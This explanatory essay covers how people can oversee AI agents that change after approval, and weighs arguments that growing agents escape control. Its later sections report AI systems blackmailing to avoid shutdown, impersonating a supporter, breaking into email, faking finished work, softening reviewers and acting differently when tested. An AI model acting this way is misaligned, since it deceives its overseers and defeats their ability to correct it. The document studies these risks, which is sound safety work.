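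Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent where a parcel is. The agent reads the order, checks the tracking page, looks up the customer's past refunds, and issues a new one. The detector flags the payment. The small model then checks the steps in reverse order. The payment and the refund lookup don't fit the request, but the two steps before them do, so the model marks the lookup as the start of the drift. If the agent had only read information, the system could have reset the conversation to an earlier step and let the agent try again. But a reset won't bring the money back, so the system sends a report to a person.

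El Hamraoui and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps. Their small model generally made the correct decision about recovery when it had information about where the drift might have begun. This is evidence for the diagnosis but not for detection, which the method leaves to another program. The researchers also assume that an agent stays off task once it has drifted, although they acknowledge that real agents may return to the task for a while. Several acceptable steps in a row could then end the search too early.

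The method looks for drift within one task, but an agent that outgrows its specification may change over hundreds of tasks. Managers with a change log and saved versions could apply a similar idea to the agent's history. Programmers already do this with ordinary software. They test a version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, then repeat the search in the half that contains the fault. Searching 1,085 changes this way would take about 11 tests. Each test would need enough prompts to distinguish a good version from a bad one, and the search could go wrong if the fault came and went. The shop would also need to have saved the old memories and tools along with the code, and to still have access to the old model.

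## Deciding which changes need fresh approval

A search through saved versions can find the change that made an agent worse, but only after the harm has begun. The shop's managers would rather decide beforehand which changes they want to see. Control here means people's power to approve a change to an agent, refuse it, and reverse it later. They can lose each power separately. The managers' approval means little if they grant every request without reading it, they can't refuse a change they never hear about, and they can't go back to an earlier version unless somebody saved it.

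Reversing a change doesn't always reverse its effects. An agent's managers can delete a note from its memory in seconds, but they can't recall the emails the agent sent while it had the note.

### Freezing, agreed limits and case-by-case review

The managers could freeze the agent, so that it stores no memories, writes no tools and keeps the model they tested. Their test results would then still apply for as long as customers asked the same kinds of question. But the agent would stop learning from its mistakes, and the shop would miss out on repairs like the one MOSS made to OpenClaw. Freezing may not be possible if the shop rents its model, because the maker can update or withdraw it.

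Alternatively, the managers could review every change. This would let the agent improve, but it would take a lot of time. Hope's code changed almost seven times a day. At half an hour per change, a person would spend more than three hours a day on reviews, not counting the proposals that Hope's own reviewers blocked. An agent that stores a note after every conversation would need far more review time.

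The third option is to agree limits beforehand. The managers describe what may change, how far, and which tests the new version has to pass, and changes within those limits go ahead without further approval. Most of the work comes at the start, because somebody has to foresee the useful changes, and managers may be tempted to set very broad limits to avoid trouble later. Small permitted changes can also add up, like the 2% weekly rise in refunds that went undetected because the baseline kept moving. The limits should therefore apply to the total change since the managers last approved the agent.

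The shop can combine these options. It could freeze the model, agree limits for memory and review each new tool.

### When a changed system counts as new in the EU

The European Union's AI Act combines agreed limits with fresh approval. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit assessment, and safety components of some regulated products. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

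The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, cites Article 3(23), which defines this as a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change becomes the system's provider and takes on all the duties of that role. The new assessment needn't repeat every test, since general EU guidance on product rules exempts aspects that the change hasn't affected.

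According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the duty applies even if the same organisation keeps using the modified system. But for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if it was "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appears in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which explains the reasoning behind the rule, describes this learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. It lists a new operating system or software architecture among the changes that may require fresh assessment.

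Most of these duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. For AI inside regulated products such as machinery, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

CERRE uses the example of a retailer to show how hard it is to decide which changes count as a substantial modification. The retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. It later uses the system to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together these changes are probably a substantial modification. The law's requirements are less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications,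 or lowers the score needed to make the shortlist. The answer depends partly on how much the first assessment covered, so a provider can avoid later assessments by describing the permitted changes broadly at the start.

The rules fit agents badly in several ways. A general-purpose assistant that isn't classed as high-risk has had no conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare it with. The Act covers a company that turns such an assistant into a hiring tool, because the company has changed its purpose. But an assistant that a company connects to all its mailboxes might begin to rank job applicants without being asked. CERRE says this provision is not well suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour, and that it is unclear who would be responsible.

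Another problem is that a team of agents could become less safe while each agent keeps its approval. CERRE gives the example of linked systems in a hospital. One estimates the risk of an operation, and others use its estimate to advise on anaesthetics and to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients and stays within its agreed plan. The other systems now receive scores outside the range their makers tested, and may perform worse although they have not changed.

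The exception for learning systems suits an agent's memory better than its tools. A provider could describe in advance what kinds of notes an agent may store and how much its error rate may vary, but would struggle to describe a tool the agent has not yet invented. The shop's agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules as long as it only handled orders and refunds, so its managers would have to decide for themselves which changes need fresh approval.

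### Approving a plan for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers seek approval for a device and some of its future changes together by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a December 2024 edition. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

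If the hospital agent that drafts discharge instructions counted as a medical device, its maker might plan to retrain the model every three months on recent cases. The plan would state where the data came from, which tests the new version had to pass and how the maker would introduce it. The impact assessment would weigh the expected gain in accuracy against risks such as worse advice for patients with rare conditions. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a maker can then carry out the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one. Some other changes still require a new application.

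This is a good model for scheduled retraining, because the maker chooses the change and can test the result before any patient depends on it. It works less well when the agent makes its own changes. If the discharge agent writes a program to calculate doses, the plan probably won't mention it. A plan that allowed "any useful tool" would cover the program but give the FDA almost nothing to assess. The maker could instead submit a procedure that restricts new tools to reading data and requires them to pass set tests in isolation. That would allow some growth, although the tests would still have to catch faults that appear only when the agent combines tools.

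### Role edits that must preserve five contracts

An agreed limit can also specify what every change must preserve, so that nobody has to predict the changes. *Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026) does this for teams of agents that revise their own set of roles. Its system, SERO, stores each role as a card that records the role's prompt, its skills, how it communicates and whether the system must protect it. SERO can add or remove a role only if the new set still satisfies five "contracts".

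| Contract | What every edit must preserve |
|---|---|
| Capability | At least one role for each required kind of expertise |
| Communication | Messages that the roles can pass to one another under their set protocols |
| Validation | A role that can find errors and send the answer back for repair |
| Aggregation | One protected role that gives the final answer |
| Output protocol | A final answer in the required format |

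Keeping the contracts isn't enough, because the edit must also improve results. SERO attempts the same task with the old and new sets of roles and calculates

R = score with the new roles − score with the old roles

It keeps the edit if all five contracts hold and R passes a threshold, and otherwise restores the old roles exactly. Ge and Guo set the threshold conservatively because one task is weak evidence. No person approves individual edits.

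Ge and Guo tested SERO on planning problems, questions about tables, and olympiad mathematics and physics. The table gives average scores for three models. The first two columns of results come from teams that began with the same roles as SERO.

| Model | Roles never change | Random edits | SERO | Team designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.1 | 42.7 | 45.6 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1 | 55.2 | 66.5 | 61.0 |
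| Qwen3-8B | 39.3 | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.5 |

Random edits did worse than no edits with every model, so changing roles doesn't in itself help a team. SERO did better than the unchanging teams, but when Ge and Guo switched off role evolution and kept the rest of SERO, scores fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. Removing its estimates of how much each role contributes, which also help to choose the roles for each task, lowered scores by up to 13.2 points. Removing the protection of essential roles lowered them by 1.0 to 1.6 points. The experiment shows that a team can revise its roles under rules like SERO's without losing accuracy, and that the revisions themselves help a little.

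The contracts protect a team's structure but not the limits of its authority. An edit that added a role for paying refunds could satisfy all five contracts and raise the score. The shop could add a sixth contract that bars any new role from having a permission the approved team lacked. The validation contract ensures only that the team keeps a validator. It wouldn't detect role drift, such as a validator that had begun to approve everything, so the managers would still have to test whether the validator did its job.

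### Sorting changes by purpose, and separating training from release

Dochkina proposes three "rings" that determine who may change what in an organisation of agents, with people keeping more control over decisions closer to the organisation's purpose. Only people may change the innermost ring, which contains the organisation's mission and values and the agents' right to sit out a task. The middle ring contains metrics, governance and audit. Agents may propose changes to these, but people must approve the changes. The outer ring contains procedures, such as coordination settings, batch sizes and thresholds, which agents may change by themselves after comparing the old and new versions in use.

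Dochkina describes the rings as a theoretical model, and nobody has yet tested them in a working organisation. The middle ring is clearly justified, because an agent that could rewrite its own tests could pass any of them. The self-improving coding agent that Robeyns and colleagues built could rewrite its overseer, a change that would have required a person's approval under this scheme.

The outer ring is more doubtful, because procedures can affect safety. In the AFlow experiment, the step that chose among three answers was procedural, yet it removed most refusals of requests for malicious code. A threshold might also be a safeguard, such as the amount above which a refund needs a person's approval. A better rule would require human approval for any change that affects the organisation's purpose or the agent's authority or safeguards, even if the change looks procedural.

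The coding agent that retrained its own model could both train a model and put it into service. Irregular argues that each ability can be a legitimate part of an engineer's work, but that together they can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. It says the owners should decide whether the agent may modify the model at all, and decide separately how they will evaluate and approve the result. An agent could then train a copy as an experiment without being able to install it.

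The same separation is useful for tools and workflows. An agent can write a tool and try it in isolation, while somebody else decides whether it enters the library. MOSS works roughly like this in normal use: it prepares and tests a repair but needs the user's approval to install it. Approval takes little effort when changes are rare, but if they come several times a day, the approver may soon stop looking at them.

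### What people do with approval requests

All these schemes except SERO rely on people to make some of the decisions, but people often approve things they shouldn't. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who didn't work in software to test three ways of controlling an assistant. Each person supervised the same simulated day, in which the assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

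One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven that exceeded the task, to the participant. Before the day began, each person in the third group set standing rules for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or could never act.

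The rules did not reduce overreach. People with rules blocked 39.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that reviewed everything and 53.9% in the group with the model. The difference from full review was statistically reliable, but the difference from the model wasn't after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 under full review to 10.9, but they saved little or no time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

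Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that these rules sent back to them, while people who reviewed every action approved only 40%. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the group with rules, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically. It isn't clear from the experiment why people with rules approved more, but they may have felt that their rules had already filtered out the dangerous requests.

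Not every approval was a mistake. In the group that reviewed everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome even though they hadn't asked for it. Yan also didn't assign people to groups entirely at random, but put all the later recruits in the group with rules. And approving an action is different from approving a change to an agent, which may be harder to judge because its effects come later. Still, the study gives managers a reason to make some firm decisions in advance, because writing "ask us" beside every kind of change amounts to case-by-case review, with all its drawbacks.

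Rules based on categories also need a reliable way to classify things. Yan built a classifier that used a language model to sort tools by their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated rules that banned whole categories, the classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. An agent that writes its own tools also writes the descriptions that such a classifier relies on. The program that made two folders identical might well have passed as harmless, because its description didn't mention that it deleted files.

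### Where institutions draw the line

Institutions have not yet agreed on which signals of self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. This is partly why the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, started a project on recursive self-improvement with a grant of $875,000. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify risk thresholds and work out how to escalate a case that crosses one. Jackson, who leads the project, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

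A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026), proposes a more specific scheme with five levels of restriction. Ordinary help with research would need no extra restrictions. A system that optimises itself towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. One that proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure would also face resource limits and compulsory outside tests. A system that does most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. The fifth level would, in principle, ban full recursive self-improvement without supervision. At every level, people would have to approve major changes before deployment.

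The Darwin Gödel Machine probably belongs at the third level, because it proposes and writes changes to its own code. The shop's agent is harder to place because it does no AI research. Levels based on how much research an AI system does would miss an agent that becomes risky because it remembers refunds.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff and public release. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments. For staff use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and after release it also has to deal with large-scale misuse. A model can therefore come under different safeguards without changing, because different people are using it.

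Some changes within a stage can also call for a new review. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for further risk assessments after a model is released. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company must revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

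These safeguards and assessments are useful to the shop if it rents the model, but its managers can't learn from them what the agent has stored in its memory or which tools it has written. OpenAI also does much of the assessment itself. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post by a critic, points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. The critic wants independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold, and OpenAI to commit in advance to a more concrete threshold.

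### Five changes to the shop's agent

The shop's managers could sort the agent's changes as follows.

| Change | What to retest | Who approves | What the shop can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| New memory | Refusals and handovers to staff | Nobody for ordinary notes; a manager for notes about money | The notes, but not the replies based on them |
| New tool | The tool on awkward cases, alone and with other tools | A developer | The tool, but not everything it has done |
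| Refund decisions | Fairness and resistance to pressure, with a new test | The managers responsible for the money | The permission, but often not the payments |
| Sub-agent | Whether it keeps to the main agent's limits | The managers, once for each kind | Its access, but not the messages it has sent |
| Retrained weights | Everything, in every system that uses the model | One person for training, another for release | The model, if the shop kept the old one |

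An agent's memory changes too often for anyone to approve each note, so limits agreed beforehand work better. The agent could freely store facts about carriers, products and delivery times. A note that linked an action with customer ratings would need a manager's approval, because the simulated agent learnt from such notes to give refunds too readily. The shop would test the agent after every hundred notes and after any note about money. If a note proved harmful, deleting it wouldn't remove later notes or tools that the agent had based on it. Restoring last month's memory would be more thorough, but the shop would also lose the useful notes added since.

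A developer should try the new complaint-matching tool on awkward cases, such as an order with two refunds or a payment the bank reversed. The agent already has two tools, so the developer should also test the new tool with each of them and with both together. This tool only reads records, so it is easy to remove. A tool that could send data or change orders would also need a manager's approval, because it would allow a new kind of action.

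The refund decisions are easier to miss, because the agent took them over without any technical change. Every few months, the managers could ask the staff what they would have to do themselves if the agent stopped. If they find that the agent in effect sets refunds, they could give the decision back to the staff or make it part of the agent's role. Making it part of the role requires a new test, perhaps using 200 past complaints with fair refunds worked out independently. The test should also include customers who exaggerate or immediately demand money. The staff who have been approving the figures shouldn't decide alone, since they may have stopped noticing errors.

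Letting the agent pay the refunds is a further step, but the managers can limit it. If the payment service enforces a cap of €500 a day and somebody checks the payments every week, at most €3,500 can go out between checks. The cap works even if the agent forgets its instructions. The managers can withdraw the permission in minutes, but asking customers to return money would be slow and unpopular. The staff would also then need to remember how to set refunds themselves.

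Suppose the agent then starts a sub-agent to write to delivery companies about lost parcels. The managers can approve this type of sub-agent once, rather than each time one is started, and allow it to read the orders concerned and write to a fixed list of companies, but not to start sub-agents of its own. The main agent might leave out a limit when it writes the sub-agent's instructions, so the shop should test the two together and give the sub-agent a separate login that expires when the task ends. The sub-agent may keep running after the main agent is stopped, so the managers also need a way to cancel that login directly.

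Finally, suppose the shop has moved to an open-weights model, and the agent proposes to train it on past conversations with customers. The person who approves the training should first check the data for names and addresses, since the new model might repeat them. Someone else should repeat all the original tests, add harmful requests and attempts to extract private data, and then decide whether to release the new model. These tests have to cover every system that shares the model. Retraining can affect everything the agent does, but the shop can reverse it quickly by loading the old parameters. However, the notes and tools the agent created with the new model would still be there, and nobody would have tested the old model with them.

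## The argument that growing agents escape control

All of the shop's precautions depend on its managers being able to refuse a change or undo it. Some researchers expect people to lose that ability as agents grow, at first over single agents and perhaps eventually over AI systems in general. Their arguments differ in detail, but most rely on something like these five premises:

1. Useful agents will gain abilities and roles after people have approved them.
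2. The evidence for an approval covers only the earlier version of the agent.
3. Safe conduct does not automatically extend to new abilities.
4. Agents with mistaken aims have reason to gain abilities and resources.
5. Overseers will not notice harmful changes and reverse them in time.

### What follows from the premises

If agents keep changing after approval, more and more of them will do work that nobody has tested them on. Agents that behaved safely in testing may not do so in that work, so with enough agents, some will act dangerously and continue until somebody notices. The premises therefore support the conclusion that people will sometimes lose control of an agent for a while. The claim about mistaken aims adds that some agents would have a reason to resist correction, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

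Companies have lost control of agents for short periods and recovered, as Amazon did after its coding agent took down a cloud service for 13 hours. A takeover would be very different. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a lecture by Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

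The five premises don't imply a takeover without further assumptions. The agents' aims would have to conflict with people's over something much larger than refunds. The agents would have to defeat organised opposition, which would probably have its own AI systems, before anyone could shut the agents down. Either one agent would have to spread widely or many would have to fail in the same way. A person can consistently accept all five premises and think a takeover very unlikely.

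Agents could gain that much power by seeking it, or people could gradually give it to them. The claim about mistaken aims matters mainly if agents seek power.

### Growth and the value of old tests

The prediction that agents will grow has the best support. Hope and MOSS already improve agents in daily use, and an owner who freezes an agent gives up those improvements while competitors keep them. But the prediction depends partly on people, who could decide that growth isn't worth the risk in some jobs. There is less evidence about new roles. In El Kandoussi's group chats, agents rarely took over an absent colleague's work. Agents may well be given new roles by people more often than they take them on their own.

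Approval evidence covers only the earlier version in the sense that nobody has tested the later one, but the old results can still be informative. After Absolute-Zero's self-training, for example, the earlier scores on general harmful requests were still a fair guide, although the code versions' earlier refusals to write malicious programs were not.

### Whether safe conduct carries over

The safety losses that researchers have measured after self-improvement show that safe conduct doesn't automatically extend to new abilities. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, goes much further and predicts a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems start to work very well in areas far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, have done. Once capability generalizes in this way, he writes, "the alignment of the system will fail to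 generalize with it".

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but it produced people who care about food, sex and status for their own sake, and who invented contraception once they were clever enough. Humans kept their abilities in the modern world but lost their apparent devotion to reproduction. Soares and others also point to an asymmetry in how a system learns. A designer with wrong beliefs about physics can learn from a bridge that falls down, but nothing comparable corrects a designer's bad values.

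Beren Millidge argued the opposite in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), on the grounds that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Someone who couldn't build a dam can still see that it would be wrong to flood an inhabited village, and a language model has read a great deal about what people value. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, tries to reconcile the two views, partly by considering how closely people supervise the system. Its values are more likely to keep up with its abilities if people keep correcting it than if it learns by itself. Byrnes remains mostly pessimistic, and an agent that writes its own tools and memories is closer to the case that worries him, where the system learns by itself.

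Experiments cannot test a sharp left turn before a system capable of one exists, but they can test whether good behaviour learned in one kind of situation appears in another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which a model acts as an agent and can get its way by doing something clearly wrong. In one dilemma, some models blackmailed an employee after learning from company emails that he was about to shut them down and that he was having an affair.

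The researchers concluded that Claude 4 had failed such tests largely because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chats. Its good behaviour in conversation hadn't extended to using tools, which is an example of the problem in the third premise. The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples. The table gives the average share of misaligned behaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime.

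| Further training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples, with reasoning about ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The successful advice came from ordinary chats in which the model discussed a user's dilemma and had no tools to misuse. Even so, training on 3 million tokens of these chats worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of alignment. Training on examples like the test lowered the test score without improving the broader results. Developers who train on such examples could make a test useless as a warning while leaving most of the problem in place.

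In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The documents' benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues had chosen tasks aimed at harmlessness for that stage. A self-improving agent usually trains on success at its work, which is a harder test of whether the benefit lasts. The researchers don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

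In December 2026, seven months after that study, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier study, because most of what Kutasov and colleagues tried first also generalised poorly, and they found the advice chats only after many attempts. Lindsey's post is about research plans and gives less detail than an experiment would, but it draws on newer models and a wider range of behaviour.

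Results from outside Anthropic are also mixed. OpenAI researchers found that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved models on several alignment tests. OpenAI didn't release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien made their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). They reproduced the main results on one open model with 20 billion parameters, including in subjects the training hadn't covered, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect their data wasn't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

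Another method, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, first teaches a model what its specification contains, which affects how it generalises from later alignment training. How far a model's safe behaviour generalises therefore seems to depend a good deal on how developers teach it. This counts against Soares's claim that failure is predictable, but only for models much weaker than the ones he had in mind. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

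### Why an agent might seek power

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro began *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a robot designed only to play chess. The robot can't win games after somebody switches it off, and it might win more with extra computing power. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being switched off and try to acquire other machines. It would also try to improve itself and to protect its goal, because a robot that stopped caring about chess would win fewer games. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them.

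In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, an agent with a mistaken final goal wouldn't necessarily correct it as it became more intelligent.

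If the shop's agent aimed only for high ratings, access to the payment service would help it, and so would stopping the managers from deleting its note about refunds. It wouldn't need to value money or survival for their own sake.

J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, tested the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He supposed that an agent's basic desires were random and asked which choices it would be more likely to make. He found a bias towards choices that leave more options open. For example, suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the second door is the better choice with a probability of 3/4. Gallow also found biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's desires, but none towards the other aims on Bostrom's list.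 He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises mathematical versions of the argument in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). One difficulty is that an agent could want more power without wanting enough to disempower humanity. The shop's agent might do better with a third tool, but it doesn't follow that it would do better by seizing the country's payment system. That would be difficult and risky, and people would fight back, so an agent with modest aims could reasonably decide against it.

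These objections weaken the claim that nearly any aim leads to a dangerous pursuit of power, but they leave room for a narrower claim about the agents that companies build. Developers train agents to finish long, difficult tasks rather than giving them random aims, and access, money and time are useful for many of those tasks. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

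His example is the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test. Field reports that the agent behind the harmful code also invented a second person to support its request and broke into the project maintainer's email. It treated a human reviewer as an obstacle, much as Omohundro would have predicted. But it was trying to complete one challenge, and nothing in the incident suggests that it sought power beyond that. The premise is therefore plausible for some agents and tasks, but the lasting ambitions that a takeover would require remain speculative.

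### What a compound agent would preserve

Omohundro's chess robot is one machine with one goal, so it is fairly clear what its survival would involve. This is less clear for an agent made of a model, a memory, tools and a workflow. Gorbachev, in *Compound Agents Agenda* (November 2026), accepts instrumental convergence but asks what it would lead such an agent to preserve and improve. Most of the agent's capability lies in the model, but it is far from clear that the agent would treat the model as itself.

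How an agent responds to changes may depend on what it identifies with. An agent that identified with its parameters might resist retraining but not shutdown, since the same parameters could be running in thousands of other places. One that identified with its memory might welcome a stronger model as long as its notes survived. If an agent that handles refunds identified with its job, it might let people replace every component but resist losing its authority over refunds.

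In *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, Variengien (2026) points out that people use "an AI" to mean a set of parameters, one running copy, or a persona such as Claude. He suggests comparing groups of cooperating copies to human organisations. A company can keep its purpose while all its staff change, and a group of agents might do the same, in which case shutting down one member would achieve little.

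Irregular's experiment gives a small reason to doubt that current agents protect their parameters. An agent with a strong drive to preserve its goals should have been wary of retraining the model that its later copies would run on. But the coding agent may not have realized that they would run on it, and Irregular wasn't testing for self-preservation. Answering Gorbachev's question would require experiments in which an agent can choose between keeping its model, its memory and its role.

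### Whether overseers would notice in time

At the Toronto lectures, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared a person supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. But some methods of oversight don't depend on understanding the system. The cap on the shop's refunds works even if the managers can't follow the agent's reasoning, as long as the agent can't bypass the payment service.

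Other methods depend on evidence that an agent can influence. Christiano said in the same series that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A test of such a system may therefore show little more than how it behaves under observation. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a more ordinary problem, in which AI systems sometimes write reports that convince a reviewer they have finished work when they haven't. Occasionally this works even when the reviewer has been instructed to look for that kind of cheating. When AI systems start the reviewing agents themselves, they sometimes give them instructions that lead to softer reviews.

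Newer models are also reasoning less visibly. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In response, Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly.

Overseers have had successes too. A human reviewer rejected the harmful code in the cybersecurity test, despite the invented supporter. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It found fixes for all ten that improved the relevant benchmarks without making the models less capable. This could speed up repairs considerably, but only for failures that people can already measure, and the premise mostly concerns failures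 nobody has noticed.

The protection that several checks give together depends heavily on whether they fail for the same reason. Suppose a harmful change has to pass four checks, and each catches 90% of such changes. If the checks fail independently, one harmful change in 10,000 gets through. If 1% of harmful changes share a feature that defeats all four, such as an agent's ability to recognise tests, about one in 100 gets through, and a fifth check of the same kind would barely reduce that rate.

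Companies have taken months to find some incidents, so overseers don't always notice in time to prevent harm, but they have been able to stop the agents once they knew. For the premise to support a takeover, overseers would have to remain unaware, or unable to act, until it was too late. Christiano told his audience that an AI system might achieve this by recruiting human allies and spreading confusion about whether it, a government or a technology company was to blame. No recorded incident has come close to this, but the record includes only failures that people discovered, so it can't rule out such a case.

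### A hospital in which nobody seeks power

Suppose a hospital approves an agent to schedule operations. It proposes dates, staff confirm them, and waiting times fall. The hospital still has to cancel some operations because earlier patients occupy beds longer than expected, so the managers let the agent estimate how long each patient will stay. Its estimates are better than the ward staff's. The managers then let it reserve beds.

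Reserving a bed for one patient means another has to wait, so the doctors ask the agent for a ranked list. They can change the order if they give a written reason. In the first month they change one ranking in five. After two years they change one in a hundred, because the agent is usually right and writing a reason takes time. The hospital moves four of its six admissions staff to other work. The agent now decides who is admitted, although its official job is still scheduling.

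People approved each step on good evidence without ever approving the overall change. If each of twenty changes removed a tenth of the admissions decisions that people still made, they would end up making only 12% of the decisions they made at the start (0.9^20).

The agent has never sought power, and it may have done exactly what the managers asked, which was to keep waits short and cancel few operations. Patients who live alone tend to stay longer, because they have nobody to look after them at home, so the agent ranks them lower. No one at the hospital chose that policy, and a doctor who looks at one list at a time is unlikely to spot it.

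The managers can still switch the agent off at any time, but they have lost most of their practical power to reverse the change. Two people can't do the work of six, the younger doctors have never ranked a waiting list by themselves, and the systems that plan staffing and operating theatres now depend on the agent's list. Switching it off would lead to cancelled operations the next morning.

Limiting the total change since approval would help, as would having doctors rank a sample of patients without seeing the agent's list. Ranking patients themselves would keep the doctors in practice and give the hospital something to compare the agent with. It would also cost money every month to guard against a problem that might never appear, which makes it an obvious target for budget cuts.

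Patients may be better off when the agent decides. If waits are shorter and fewer people die, the hospital might sensibly let it, just as it already relies on machines to analyse blood. Giving up control in return for better care would be fair if the managers did so openly and someone could still tell when the arrangement was no longer fair, but the hospital staff who could have judged this have moved to other jobs.

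### From one hospital to a whole society

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that something similar could happen to entire societies. People influence institutions through votes and purchases, but also because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. If AI systems did most of this work, institutions would lose one of their reasons to serve people. Similarly, governments that live mainly on oil revenue don't depend on taxpayers and are often less responsive to them.

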